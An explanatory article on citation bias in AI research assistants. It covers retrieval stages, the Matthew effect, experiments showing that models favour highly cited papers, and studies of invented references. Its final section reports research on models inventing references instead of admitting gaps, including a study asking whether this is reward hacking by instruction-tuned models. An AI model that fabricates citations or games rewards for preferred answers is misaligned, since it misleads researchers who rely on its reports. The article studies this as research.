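# Citation bias in AI research assistants and literature synthesis tools

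## How an AI tool comes to cite a paper, and what counts as bias

AI research assistants are programs that suggest references, search the scientific literature and write summaries of it with citations. They are built on a large language model, a system that learns to produce text by training on a huge body of it. Some are general chatbots, such as ChatGPT, while others, such as Elicit, Consensus and Google's Scholar Labs, are made for researchers. Citation bias is a systematic difference between the works that a person or tool cites and a stated baseline, such as the references a human author chose for the same paper. Two studies that use different baselines can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same tool and both be right.

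Citations lead readers to earlier work, and administrators count them when they judge research. A tool's choice of citations can therefore affect researchers' careers as well as what people read. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2025), in *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, argue that papers cited in AI-written reports may then be cited more often by people who use those reports.

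### Memory, retrieval and deep research

A language model can cite from memory, using what it absorbed in training to produce plausible titles, authors and journals without searching for anything. For example, in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) masked the citations in the introductions of 166 machine-learning papers and asked models to suggest the missing works without web access. A work cited from memory may not exist, because the model composes the reference instead of copying it from a record.

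With retrieval, software searches an index or the web and gives the results to the model, which uses them to write its answer. Many searches compare meanings as well as words. To compare meanings, the software turns the query and every passage in the index into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and looks for passages whose embeddings are close to the query's.

A deep-research tool repeats this loop several times, reading what it finds and planning the next search, before it writes a report with citations. In *Scholar Labs Early Review* (2025), the librarian Aaron Tay distinguishes this from "deep search", where a tool spends similar effort on finding and screening papers but returns a list without a synthesis. Tay considers screening the easier job because the tool can judge each paper alone and never has to weigh papers that contradict one another. For bias, the main difference is that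 deep search leaves the last round of selection to the reader, while a deep-research tool does most of it.

### One question, followed through a tool

Suppose a researcher asks whether later school start times improve teenagers' grades, and specialists agree that 20 papers are relevant to the question. Eight of them are famous, meaning they are among the most-cited 10% of papers from their field and year. The other twelve are little known.

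The tool can find only what is in its index, which lacks a doctoral thesis and an article in a Korean journal. That leaves 18 papers. Next the tool turns the question into search terms. Two papers use "bell schedules" and never "start times", so a keyword search misses both, though an embedding search might not. Tay had the same problem in practice while looking for a paper without remembering its title. Scholar Labs found it only after Tay made the query more specific and limited the dates to the last five years.

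The next step is ranking. Suppose the search returns hundreds of results and the tool uses only the top 30. It then misses two relevant papers ranked 45th and 210th. Real tools have similar cut-offs. Scholar Labs stopped at 300 results when Tay tested it in November 2025, and Ai2 Asta, an assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, keeps 50 passages. The ranking often depends on more than the topic. Google Scholar gives heavy weight to citation counts, according to the University of British Columbia's wiki, so famous papers tend to come first.

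From the 30 candidates the model now chooses what to use, and it takes 11 of the 14 relevant papers that have survived. One more disappears in the writing, when the model cuts the only sentence that needed it. (A model can also keep a paper at this stage and attach it to a claim the paper does not support.)

| After this stage | Famous papers left, of 8 | Little-known papers left, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
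| Coverage of the index | 8 | 10 |
| Wording of the query | 8 | 8 |
| Ranking | 8 | 6 |
| Choice among the results | 6 | 5 |
| Writing | 6 | 4 |

Recall is the share of the relevant papers, as listed by experts, that a tool finds. Here it is 50% overall, but 75% for the famous papers and 33% for the rest. The whole gap existed before the model chose any papers, since all eight famous papers survived the ranking but only six of the other twelve did. Someone who saw only the finished report might well blame the model's choices, but the index, the search terms and the ranking had already removed six of the eight little-known papers missing from the report.

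Tay reports a study of Google Scholar that measured losses in this way. Gaps in coverage caused the smallest loss, since the index held 97.2% of the papers the study looked for. A realistic query returned 72.6% of them, and only 46.4% were within the first 1,000 results, the most Google Scholar will show.

### The Matthew effect and cumulative advantage

The idea that credit goes to those who already have it is much older than AI research assistants. The sociologist Robert K. Merton, in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), drew it from Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, and he later acknowledged that she should have been a co-author. The laureates repeatedly said that eminent scientists get too much credit, and unknown ones too little, for comparable work. They saw this mainly when a famous and an obscure scientist wrote a paper together or independently made the same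 discovery. Merton named the pattern after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, "unto every one that hath shall be given".

In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), Merton describes a case reported by the biologists Richard Lewontin and John Hubby. They wrote two papers as equal partners, alternating the order of their names, and a journal printed the papers back to back. Lewontin was then better known among population geneticists. The paper that listed him as senior author received about 525 citations, and the one that listed Hubby received about 310. The comparison is imperfect because one paper described a method and the other its results, but Lewontin and Hubby attributed the gap to reputation.

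Merton also thought the effect could be useful. A chemist in the 1960s read about half of one percent of the articles in chemistry journals, and a well-known name on a paper could get a new finding noticed. On this view, the effect is unfair to individual scientists but helps the community notice new findings. The same argument could defend a tool that puts famous papers first, but only if those papers are good guides to the rest of the literature.

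The historian of science Derek de Solla Price extended the idea from people to papers and gave it a mathematical form in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976). In his account, a paper with many citations is more likely to gain another than a paper with few. Price distinguished this from Merton's effect. The verse in Matthew also describes taking away from "him that hath not", whereas in Price's process a paper that attracts no citation loses nothing, though it falls behind papers that do.

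The Matthew effect now refers to the tendency of already recognised papers and scientists to receive further recognition out of proportion to their merit. The disproportion is hard to establish because citation counts can show that recognised work receives more recognition, but they don't separately measure merit.

### What human authors cite

Language models learn from text written by people, who tend to cite well-known work and authors. Researchers cannot read everything, so they use citation counts as a shortcut for quality. *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* (2023) describes how this can concentrate attention, because each new citation adds to the counts that later researchers rely on. In a small survey on reasons for citing, *A Probe into Causes of Non-citation Based on Survey Data* (2015), about 46% of respondents named the popularity of the cited author. Better evidence comes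 from *Status drives how we cite* (2020), in which Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues surveyed 9,380 authors about references in their own papers. The survey randomly showed or hid each reference's citation count. Authors who saw the counts gave lower quality ratings to references in the bottom half of the citation range than authors who did not.

Authors also favour recent work. *Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh and colleagues, 2023) found that papers on language processing receive most of their citations in the first years after publication, and progressively fewer after that. How strongly authors favour recent work varies by field. *Citation Amnesia* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024) found that the average age of a reference was 9.4 years in language processing and 14.9 in history.

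It is less clear whether the habit of citing recent work is growing. Wahle and colleagues found that the share of references older than ten years has fallen in many fields since about 2015 or 2019, most steeply in natural language processing. *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (Nguyen and Eger, 2024) found that in quantitative fields outside computer science, the average reference got older between 2013 and 2022. This would be expected if authors drew evenly on all past work, since the literature spans a longer period each year. Both studies found that AI research has shifted towards citing newer work, so a tool tested only on AI papers is compared against unusually recent human references.

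Self-citation is common. *Coauthorship and citation in scientific publishing* (Martin, Ball and colleagues, 2013) examined nearly half a million physics papers from 1893 to 2009 and found that about 20% of citations throughout that period were to the authors' own work. *A small world of citations?* (Wallace, Larivière and Gingras, 2011) found a self-citation rate of about 20% in the natural and medical sciences and 10% in the social sciences and humanities.

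The evidence that researchers cite collaborators as a favour is weaker than often assumed. In Martin and colleagues' physics data, authors returned 43.8% of citations from former co-authors and 13.5% of those from other people. But former co-authors usually work on the same topics and would have reason to cite each other anyway, and the study had no model that could account for this. Wallace and colleagues examined more than two million papers and, after excluding self-citations, found little tendency to cite people close by in the collaboration network.

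### Four baselines and four verdicts

The imaginary report on school start times cites ten papers, six of them famous. Suppose that 18 of the 30 candidates shown to the model were famous, and that half the references in a published article on the same question were to famous work.

| Baseline | Famous papers expected in ten | Verdict on the tool's six |
|---|---|---|
| Field average | 1 | Strong tilt |
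| Expert-made list | 4 | Moderate tilt |
| Human reference list | 5 | Slight tilt |
| Random choice from the same candidates | 6 | No tilt |

The field average compares each cited paper with all papers from its field and year, one in ten of which is by definition in the most-cited tenth. Almost any sensible bibliography will exceed that share and so appear biased, because authors cite papers that somebody has found useful, and many papers never reach that point. Citation rank is more useful as a common scale for comparing a tool with a human author.

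Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, use such ranks alongside the human reference list. They gave a model the title, authors, journal, year and abstract of 10,000 published papers and asked for as many references as each paper had. They call the papers' own references "ground truth", as in the earlier experiment on machine-learning papers. That label is too generous, because those references carry all the habits described above. A difference from them shows that a tool departs from human practice, and a perfect match would show that it had copied the habits.

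In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) isolated the moment of selection by comparing models' citations with random choices. They showed models random panels of 30 papers from a pool of 120 and let them cite at most ten. For each answer, they then randomly drew as many papers from the same panel as the model had cited. One measure, the top-decile share, is the percentage of all citations that go to the most-cited tenth of the papers. Random picking gives 15.6% rather than 10% because the top twelve papers are identified after the draw, as the ones picked most often. Since the experiment hid real citation counts, "most-cited" means most cited within the experiment, so a model can concentrate its citations on a few papers that aren't famous.

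Choices that differ from random show a preference, but that preference may be justified, since a good reader should prefer relevant papers to irrelevant ones. Alemohammad and colleagues therefore gave some of the same panels to eight specialists. The top tenth of papers received 18.9% of the specialists' citations, compared with 18.7% expected by chance (the chance figure is higher here because there were fewer panels). This suggests that the papers in the pool were about equally worth citing, although one specialist completed 41 of the 53 panels, so the result mostly reflects that person's choices.

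A list made by experts is the closest thing to a standard for what a tool should find. The list usually comes from a finished systematic review, in which researchers search several databases by a fixed plan and screen the results. Measured against this list, a tool is biased if its recall is lower for one group of papers than for another, as with the 75% and 33% above. The list can still be incomplete, since the databases the reviewers searched may have missed the same Korean article.

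### Why medians, and when fame is deserved

Citation counts are extremely uneven. Merton's 1988 essay quotes figures for some 19 million articles from 1961 to 1980. Of these, 0.3% had more than a hundred citations, and 58% of the articles cited at all had exactly one. With such data, a few very high counts can make the mean unrepresentative. If nine references have 20 citations each and a tenth has 50,000, the mean is 5,018, which is far from every actual count. The median, the middle value, is 20. In the machine-learning experiment, the counts ran from zero to around 100,000, and Algaba and colleagues compared medians for both the models and the human authors.

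Older papers have also had longer to collect citations, so a tool that merely preferred older work would appear to prefer highly cited work. Algaba and colleagues therefore repeated their comparison within separate publication periods.

Even a careful comparison leaves open whether the famous paper was the right one to cite. Teplitskiy and colleagues asked authors how much each reference had influenced their research, and for 54% of references, authors reported little or no influence. The chance that a reference had a major influence rose with its fame, from 6.2% for a paper with one citation to 15.6% at 1,000 citations and 20.6% at 10,000. So on the whole, authors cite famous papers with better reason than obscure ones. But part of that influence may come from status, because authors hear of famous papers from colleagues more often, read them more closely, and discover them earlier in a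 project, when they can still change the research.

So in the school example, citing a famous paper is a mistake only if one of the eight missing little-known papers would have been a better reference for the sentence, and someone has to read both papers to find out.

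## Experiments in which models cite from memory

The largest experiments on citing from memory use citation counts to check whether the references a model names are more highly cited than the ones the human authors chose. Because no search engine is involved, any bias toward highly cited papers must come either from what the model learned in training or from how the researchers decide which of its references are real. Much of the argument depends on the second possibility.

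### Masked citations in 166 machine-learning papers

Algaba and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 166 machine-learning papers from four leading conferences. The papers first appeared online between March 2022 and October 2023, after the cut-off date of GPT-4's training data, so the model could not have memorised their reference lists. The researchers kept each paper's author names, abstract and introduction, and replaced every citation with a number in square brackets. They then prompted GPT-4 to give an explicit reference for each number. The introductions contained 3,066 references, and the researchers ran GPT-4 on the whole set five times.

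To find out which of GPT-4's references existed, the researchers looked up each title in the Semantic Scholar database and compared the title and authors' names with those in the three closest records. They checked this procedure by hand on 100 references and found five mistakes, all of them real references classed as non-existent.

About 64% of GPT-4's references were real, with little variation between the five runs. These had a median citation count 1,326 higher than that of the references the human authors had chosen.

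That comparison is not quite fair, because GPT-4's references were more likely to be real where humans had cited famous work than where they had cited little-known work. Algaba and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each real reference with the human reference with the same number. The gap shrank only slightly, to 1,257.

It also persisted in each of the six publication periods they examined, and was largest for works from before 1989 and after 2009. The conclusion did not change with title length, number of authors or place of publication, or when they counted only "influential" citations, a narrower Semantic Scholar measure meant to exclude passing mentions.

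GPT-4's references changed a good deal from run to run but still favoured famous work. Two runs shared about 17% of their references on average. Only 7% of GPT-4's references matched the human reference at the same number, or about 13% where the number stood for a single work.

The researchers also told GPT-4 which of its references did not exist and asked for replacements. This raised the share of real references to about 87%. The replacements had nearly the same properties as the first batch, so asking for corrections gives a user more usable references but not less famous ones.

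In July 2024 Algaba and colleagues repeated the experiment with two stronger models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, running each three times. Between 72% and 74% of GPT-4o's references were real, and between 84% and 90% of Claude's. Both models showed a similar bias towards highly cited work. The higher shares of real references are harder to interpret, because the 166 papers were in these models' training data, and some of the improvement may be recall.

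### Ten thousand papers in nineteen fields

The larger study by Algaba and colleagues, posted as a preprint in April 2025 and published in *Quantitative Science Studies* in 2026, covers 19 fields, from philosophy to materials science. It uses a random sample of 10,000 papers from 17.5 million published in highly ranked journals between 1999 and 2021. GPT-4o was given only abstracts and bibliographic details, which contain much less information than the introductions given to GPT-4.

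The researchers requested 274,951 references and found matching database records for 116,939, or about 43%. They counted a match only if the title was nearly identical to the one in the database and the author names agreed reasonably well. When they checked 100 references by hand, all 42 matched references were real, but so were five of the 58 unmatched ones. The share of references that exist is therefore probably a few points higher than 43%.

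In every field, the matched references had a higher median citation count than the human references. About 90% of the matched references were among the top 10% most-cited papers from their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%. The share of human references in the top 1% was less than half as large.

These figures describe only the references that turned out to be real. Those made up 43% of the references GPT-4o gave, and 60% of them were in the top 1%, so about 26% of all its references were identifiable papers from the top 1%. That may not be far from the human share. A user who checks the list and deletes the fakes will still end up with a very famous set of papers, but it doesn't follow that 60% of GPT-4o's attempted references were to famous papers.

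Hindsight may also contribute. An author writing in 2003 could not know which papers from 2001 would become classics, but a model from 2024 has learned from two decades of text that cites them. Mobini, Holst and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased*, reused the data and found that about 6% of the real papers GPT-4o suggested came out after the paper they were suggested for, so its human authors could not have cited them. But hindsight can't explain the result in machine learning, where GPT-4's training data ended before the citing papers appeared. If anything, the human authors knew more than the model about which recent work had become important.

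### Comparing four papers with four

Algaba and colleagues designed a control for the bias that counting only real references could produce by itself. Suppose a published article on school start times has ten references. A model is asked for ten references and gives four that exist. The other six match no record, so nobody can look up their citations.

| References | Citation counts | Median |
|---|---|---|
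| Human list, all ten | 9,000; 2,500; 900; 400; 150; 90; 60; 30; 12; 5 | 120 |
| Human list, four most cited | 9,000; 2,500; 900; 400 | 1,700 |
| Model's four real papers | 14,000; 6,000; 2,800; 700 | 4,400 |

The model looks extremely biased when compared with the whole human list, with a median of 4,400 citations against 120. But a hypothetical second model could try to cite exactly the ten papers on the human list and garble every title except the four best known. Its real references would have a median of 1,700 citations, 14 times the human figure, so it would look biased too, although its only error was getting six titles wrong.

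The control compares the model's four real papers with the four most-cited papers on the human list. The garbling model shows no gap, because the two sets are the same. The first model still shows one, at 4,400 citations against 1,700.

When Algaba and colleagues did this for all 10,000 papers, the gap remained statistically significant in 14 of the 19 fields. In those fields, losing little-known references from a list that was otherwise as famous as the authors' own cannot explain the tilt. The test is demanding because it assumes that the model always loses the least-cited papers first, whereas a real model will sometimes garble a famous title too.

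The five exceptions were history, philosophy, geography, geology and medicine. The test is so demanding that a field could fail it and still have a bias. Philosophy had only 15 papers, too few to detect much. Medicine was one of the largest fields in the sample, so a shortage of papers is an unlikely explanation for its result. The loss of little-known references might account for most or all of the gap in medicine, so the headline figures probably deserve less weight there than in chemistry or physics.

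The control cannot recover citation counts for the 157,558 references that matched nothing. Some of them may be garbled references to obscure papers. If so, GPT-4o's citations would have been less skewed toward famous papers had it reproduced every title correctly. This hardly matters to someone compiling a bibliography, who can use only the real references, but it matters more for predicting how the skew will change as models improve. If it came mainly from garbled titles, it would shrink as models garbled fewer of them.

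At least 84% of Claude 3.5's references were real, which left little room for hidden losses. In the toy list, dropping the least-cited of the ten human references raises the median only from 120 to 150. Losses on that scale could not produce a large gap, yet Claude's references showed a similar tilt to GPT-4's. This suggests that accurate recall alone does not remove the tilt, although the evidence comes from a single field and from papers that Claude had seen in training.

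Algaba and colleagues hypothesize that a heavily cited paper appears many times in the training text, so a model is more likely to learn its title correctly and reproduce it. They did not test this, but it fits the observation that GPT-4 invented references most often where the human authors had cited obscure work.

### Famous, but mostly on topic

GPT-4o's suggestions were related to the specific paper, so its high median did not come from attaching the same few classics to everything. About 9% of its real suggestions were in the paper's own reference list, compared with 0.04% when the researchers swapped in references from other papers in the same field. Judging by their embeddings, GPT-4o's titles were also about as close in meaning to the paper's title and abstract as the human references were.

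GPT-4o's invented references had titles that fitted the abstract very well, and they scored slightly higher for closeness in meaning than the real ones. This closeness is therefore a poor sign that a reference is real, and a user who judges a list by whether the titles sound right will be more easily fooled by the fakes.

About 29% of the real suggestions appeared for more than one of the 10,000 papers, which Algaba and colleagues interpret as a preference for a recurring set of works. Human authors also reuse references, and without the same figure for them, it is hard to say how unusual 29% is.

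### Titles, teams, journals and self-citation

In both experiments, the models' references had shorter titles and fewer authors than the human references. In the machine-learning experiment, the median title had 58 characters, compared with 62 for the human references, and the median number of authors was two instead of three. In the larger study, the human references mostly had two to six authors, while the GPT-4o references that existed mostly had one to three.

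The tilts toward short titles and small teams could arise without a preference for either. Algaba and colleagues point out that a longer string of text is harder to learn and to reproduce without a mistake. A mistake can also make a citation to a real paper match no record, so papers with long titles are more likely to be left out of the comparison. Whatever its cause, the tilt toward small teams could reduce the visibility of fields in which most work comes from large collaborations.

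In the larger study, GPT-4o also favoured prestigious journals. *Cell*, *JAMA* and *Circulation* were among the ten most common journals in its real references but not in the human ones. *PLOS ONE*, which publishes a very large number of papers without selecting for importance, was in the human top ten but not in GPT-4o's. In the machine-learning experiment, however, the models' choice of venues was close to humans'.

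Self-citation fell in every field, even though the prompt included the authors' names. GPT-4o's lists still had more self-citations in fields where human authors cite themselves more. The rate may have fallen because many self-citations are to minor earlier papers, which a model is unlikely to reproduce from memory. If so, the drop comes from the same bias towards famous work and is not evidence of restraint. It also isn't clearly an improvement. Some self-citations are padding, but a paper that continues the authors' previous study has to cite it, and a list from memory may well leave it out.

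### Why invented references look more recent

The references that GPT-4o named in the larger study were more recent overall than the human ones, but the invented references accounted for the difference. Algaba and colleagues separated the real references from the invented ones and found that the real ones had the same median publication year as the human list.

References with recent dates were less likely to exist, which can make the real references look older than the invented ones even when a model cites old and recent years equally often. Suppose a model writes 100 references dated 2005 and 100 dated 2018, and that 50 of the first group and 25 of the second are real. Then 50 of the 75 real references are from 2005, while 75 of the 125 invented ones are from 2018.

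The medians in the larger study were equal even though the distributions of publication dates differed. GPT-4o's real references included too few works from before 2000, too many from 2000 to 2012, and too few from the most recent years. A researcher who relied on them would miss both older literature and the latest results.

In the machine-learning experiment, the real references GPT-4 generated were older than the human ones, while the dates of its invented references were closer to the human pattern. Part of the reason is that AI researchers cite unusually recent work. GPT-4's training data also ended before the latest papers came out. But the training cutoff can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which had later training data, produced much the same pattern.

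### Gender, race and country

A model that favours famous papers might also favour men, white authors or authors from rich countries, because highly cited authors are not representative of all scientists. In *Who Gets Recommended?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for such effects in four areas of AI research: machine learning, deep learning, reinforcement learning and language processing. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the Chinese model GLM-4 for 50 important papers and 50 important scholars in each area. They repeated every request at three times of day and compared the results with their own lists, which they had compiled by sorting on citation counts and then screening by hand.

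Tian and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in gender, race or country between the scholars the models recommended and those on the benchmark list. The share of scholars from developing countries was higher in all three models' answers than on the benchmark, but not significantly. They suggest that the developers may have trained the models to reduce bias. This is a guess, because the experiment could not distinguish the effect of such training from chance.

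The models matched the benchmark almost exactly, but the benchmark itself consisted mostly of men, so they reproduced its imbalance without adding to it. Small samples could also easily hide a moderate bias. If a fifth of the 50 scholars on a benchmark list are women, the share of women on a model's list of 50 would have to differ by roughly 15 percentage points for the difference to be significant in a standard test.

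The country result depends on a coarse division that counts every country below the top band of the United Nations' Human Development Index as developing. Tian and colleagues used software to guess race from names. They checked their main method against two other programs, and one agreed with it fairly well and the other poorly. The gender labels were much more stable, at least after the researchers excluded ambiguous names.

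The study's abstract reports that models tend to recommend highly cited literature, but the test in the paper rejected that hypothesis because the recommended papers had fewer citations on average than the benchmark papers. The benchmark explains this apparent contradiction with the two experiments above. Tian and colleagues built it largely by picking the most-cited papers in each area, so a model could strongly favour highly cited work and still have a lower average than the benchmark. They also counted any recommended paper with fewer than 100 citations as false, which removed many of the little-known papers that a test for citation bias would need.

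The models' papers probably looked recent because the same benchmark, a list sorted by citations, leans towards older papers. Accuracy was poor, with only 20% of Claude's recommended papers, 15% of GPT-4o's and 3% of GLM-4's appearing on the expert list. The study is better evidence about recommended people than about recommended papers, and it covers only one discipline.

### Telling a model's list from a human one

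Most of the biases described so far are differences between averages, and might not be visible in a single reference list. Mobini and colleagues tested whether software could distinguish a model's reference list from a human one. For each paper in the larger study, they built one network from the human references and another from the GPT-4o references that actually exist, linking two works whenever one cited the other. They trimmed the human lists at random so that both networks were the same size. They then trained classifiers to label each network as human or model-made. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

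| Information available to the classifier | Accuracy, GPT-4o | Accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the citation network | 61% | 54% |
| Embeddings of the titles | 83% | 77% |
| Network and embeddings together | 93–94% | 94–95% |

The number of links in the network and how tightly they cluster did little to distinguish the models' lists from human ones. The same measures separated human lists from random lists in the same field about 90% of the time, so they were not too crude. Lists of famous papers and lists of lesser-known ones can have similar networks because each network includes only links between works on the same list. It leaves out a paper's 10,000 citations from elsewhere, and famous papers on one subject can cite one another much as ordinary papers do.

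Classifiers distinguished model-made reference lists from human ones with 93% accuracy, using the meaning of the cited titles. Mobini and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the title embeddings with random numbers, which reduced accuracy to chance. They don't know which aspect of meaning the classifiers used. It could be prestige, age, a preference for methods over theory, or something nobody has thought to measure. The result therefore shows that model-made lists differ consistently from human ones, but not that they are biased in favour of anything in particular.

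Part of the difference is common to models from different companies. Classifiers trained to recognise GPT-4o's lists, without seeing any of Claude's, still identified Claude's lists with 68% to 80% accuracy. Shared training text is a plausible explanation, though the experiment did not test it. If it is right, asking a second model for suggestions will correct less of the first model's bias than a user might hope.

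### Old models without a search engine

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and GLM-4 from 2024, so all four are old by the standards of late 2026. The existence rates in particular are a poor guide to current models, because they already differed widely between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, which came out about a year apart.

The tilt towards famous work has persisted in newer models. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and found that the papers they cited had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those chosen by humans. Mobini and colleagues added Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) as a check. It produced no real references for 89 of the 10,000 papers, compared with 779 for GPT-4o, but its lists were about as easy to recognise as GPT-4o's when the classifier had both the network and the titles.

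None of these models could search. Algaba and colleagues left search out partly to isolate what the models had learned and partly because they expected tools that rely on existing databases to repeat the effects of existing search engines. The first reason is sound, but the second assumes that the search engine largely determines which papers get cited. A model with search still writes the query and selects which results to cite, and what it learned in training can affect both.

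## Experiments on invented references

Models may invent references for the same reason they favour famous papers. Algaba and colleagues suggested that a model learns a paper's details more exactly the more often they appear in its training text. If so, it will retain only fragments of a rarely mentioned paper and fill the gaps with plausible names and words.

Suppose a model tries to cite ten famous papers and ten little-known ones on school start times. It correctly cites nine of the famous papers and three of the little-known ones, and invents references in place of the other eight. The list looks biased toward famous papers because they make up nine of its twelve real references, although only half of the papers the model tried to cite were famous.

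Developers rarely publish their training text, so researchers can't count how often a paper appears in it. Most of the experiments below use citation counts or the familiarity of a topic instead.

### Exact recall and plausible parts

Niimi's *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of how a model fills the gaps. When asked for papers on a marketing method called RFM analysis, GPT-4.1 gave a nonexistent article titled "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making". Two of its listed authors had written a real paper on product preferences, its title began like that of another real paper, and the journal was real.

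In the main experiment, GPT-4.1 named five recent papers on each of 20 computer-science topics without a search tool. Niimi checked all 100 by hand in Google Scholar. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 were real papers with some details wrong, and 17 were invented.

Niimi then compared the references above and below the median citation count. On a scale where an invented reference scores 0, a flawed one 1 and a correct one 2, the highly cited group averaged 1.245 and the less cited group 0.725. This comparison is partly circular. Real papers score at least 1, so an average of 0.725 means the less cited group includes invented references, which have no citations to count. If all 17 invented references were in that group, its real papers averaged about 1.09, which removes most of the gap.

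The better evidence comes from the real papers alone, where GPT-4.1 reproduced highly cited papers more accurately. Niimi scored how closely each generated reference resembled the true record, and this similarity had a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the paper's citation count.

Niimi also describes two thresholds: a turning point at about 90 citations and nearly verbatim recall above about 1,250. The second is doubtful because it is the lowest citation count among the nearly perfect references, and references to some papers with far more citations contained errors. GPT-4.1 gave the wrong year, venue and last author for a paper with 12,218 citations. Niimi's fitted curve also rises gradually. On a scale from 0 (worst match) to 1 (best match), it gives 0.24 at 10 citations, 0.50 at 90, 0.80 at 1,250 and 0.92 at 10,000.

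Models recall some parts of a reference more accurately than others. Among the flawed references in Niimi's study, titles and first authors became more accurate as citation counts rose, while co-authors and journal names were mostly wrong below about 1,000 citations. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), which also covers computer science, found that every model tested was least accurate on the author field.

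Niimi concludes that the model hardly learned publication years, because their accuracy did not rise with citation counts. But the prompt may explain this result, since Niimi asked for recent papers and included a template with the year 2023. The four errors that Niimi analyses in detail all have that year, although the real papers came out between 2020 and 2022.

Years were much more accurate in a larger test without search. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined references that named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it, such as a DOI, the permanent code that publishers assign to an article. The year was right in 95.8% of these references, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. When the list was wrong, the model had usually named the first author correctly and invented the others.

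If models recall real references and compose invented ones, the real ones should also recur more often when someone repeats the request. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in the output of most of the 13 models it examined, and the real references that recurred most were very well-known papers.

### Familiar and unfamiliar disorders

Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, tested the idea by comparing three mental disorders with different amounts of research behind them, rather than by using citation counts. In June 2025 they asked GPT-4o for two literature reviews on each disorder, a general one and one on digital treatments, with at least 20 citations per review. They searched for all 176 references by hand.

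| Disorder | Invented, general review | Invented, digital treatments | Invented, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 1 of 35 | 3 of 33 | 6% |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 | 11 of 24 | 28% |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 | 4 of 17 | 29% |

The difference between depression and the other two disorders is large, but it comes from only six reviews. References within one review are not independent, because a model that invents one may go on to invent more, but the significance tests treated them as independent. The narrower topic had no consistent effect. It raised the rate of invented references for binge eating disorder. The rate was lower for body dysmorphic disorder, but that difference could be due to chance.

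Requiring 20 citations may also have contributed. More than 100 trials have tested digital treatments for depression, compared with about a dozen for binge eating disorder. A model could cite all of the binge eating trials correctly and still have fewer than 20 references.

Most of the invented references came with a DOI, and 21 of these 33 DOIs led to a real but unrelated article. A working link therefore doesn't prove that a reference exists, and the reader has to check that the linked article's title matches the one cited.

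### Ten models and 69,557 references

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, measured on a much larger scale how often models invent references and how often the real ones have been cited. Ten models answered prompts on 101 topics in engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, and software looked up their 69,557 references in three databases. The share classed as invented ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The median citation count of the real references ranged from 359 to 1,133, depending on the model, compared with medians that Naser gives as 50 to 100 for the fields as a whole.

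That contrast is weak evidence of bias, because the prompts were requests for famous papers. One was for "the most important and influential papers" on a topic, and the other was for "the most significant recent advances". An expert who answered well would also have listed highly cited work, so the right baseline is an expert's answer to the same question.

The invention rates are probably too high. The software scored each reference out of 100 for its match with a database record, with up to 60 points for the title and 20 each for the authors and the year, and counted anything below 80 as invented. A reference with the right authors and year but only half the words of the title scores 70, so it counts as invented. Naser used a model with web search to check 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, and it classified 71 of them as real. Lowering the threshold to 65, which probably gives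 more accurate figures for this set of references, reduces the range to between 9.3% and 23.8% and the overall rate from 41.7% to 17.4%.

The rates for the two prompts don't fit the total either. Naser reports that, by the strict threshold, 74.1% of references were invented when the prompt asked for recent work and 55.0% when it asked for seminal work. Both rates are above the overall 41.7%, which is impossible if all the references came from these two prompts.

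A third kind of prompt, in which the models chose five papers from a list that Naser supplied, probably explains the difference. The numbers of topics, wordings and repetitions imply 6,060 answers from memory, which leaves another 6,060 that used the lists. At five papers each, about 30,000 of the 69,557 references would have come from the lists, and nearly all of those should be real. If about 65% of the rest were invented, the overall rate would be 37%, close to the reported rate.

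If this is right, the headline rates cover both references the models recalled and references they copied from a list. GPT-5-mini gave only 3,555 references, of which up to 3,030 could have come from the lists, so its low rate may be a poor measure of its memory. The citation counts would also partly reflect which papers Naser put on the lists. The ranking of the models is therefore weak evidence. The effect of wording is more convincing, since all ten models invented more when asked for recent work, which has had less time to appear in training text.

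*Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance and Reliability for Citations and References* (Mugaanyi, Cai and colleagues, 2024) checked 102 references from GPT-3.5. It found that 73% of the references in the natural sciences and 77% in the humanities existed, a difference well within chance. Naser also misdescribes this study, reporting that it checked 3,451 references from four models and found invention rates above 80% for prompts about lower-income countries. The error matters for geographic bias because the study did not compare countries.

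### Why a model answers when it cannot recall

Rarity can explain why a model fails to recall a reference, but not why it invents one instead of admitting the gap. No invented references appeared in 3,030 answers to prompts that explicitly told models not to cite anything. Naser argues from this that models invent references only when someone asks for them, but the result shows only that the models followed instructions.

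Naboulsi's *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) is a better test of the request's effect. Naboulsi used 900 questions about well-known works, little-cited works and works that do not exist to compare base models, which are trained only to continue text, with versions of the same models trained further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer.

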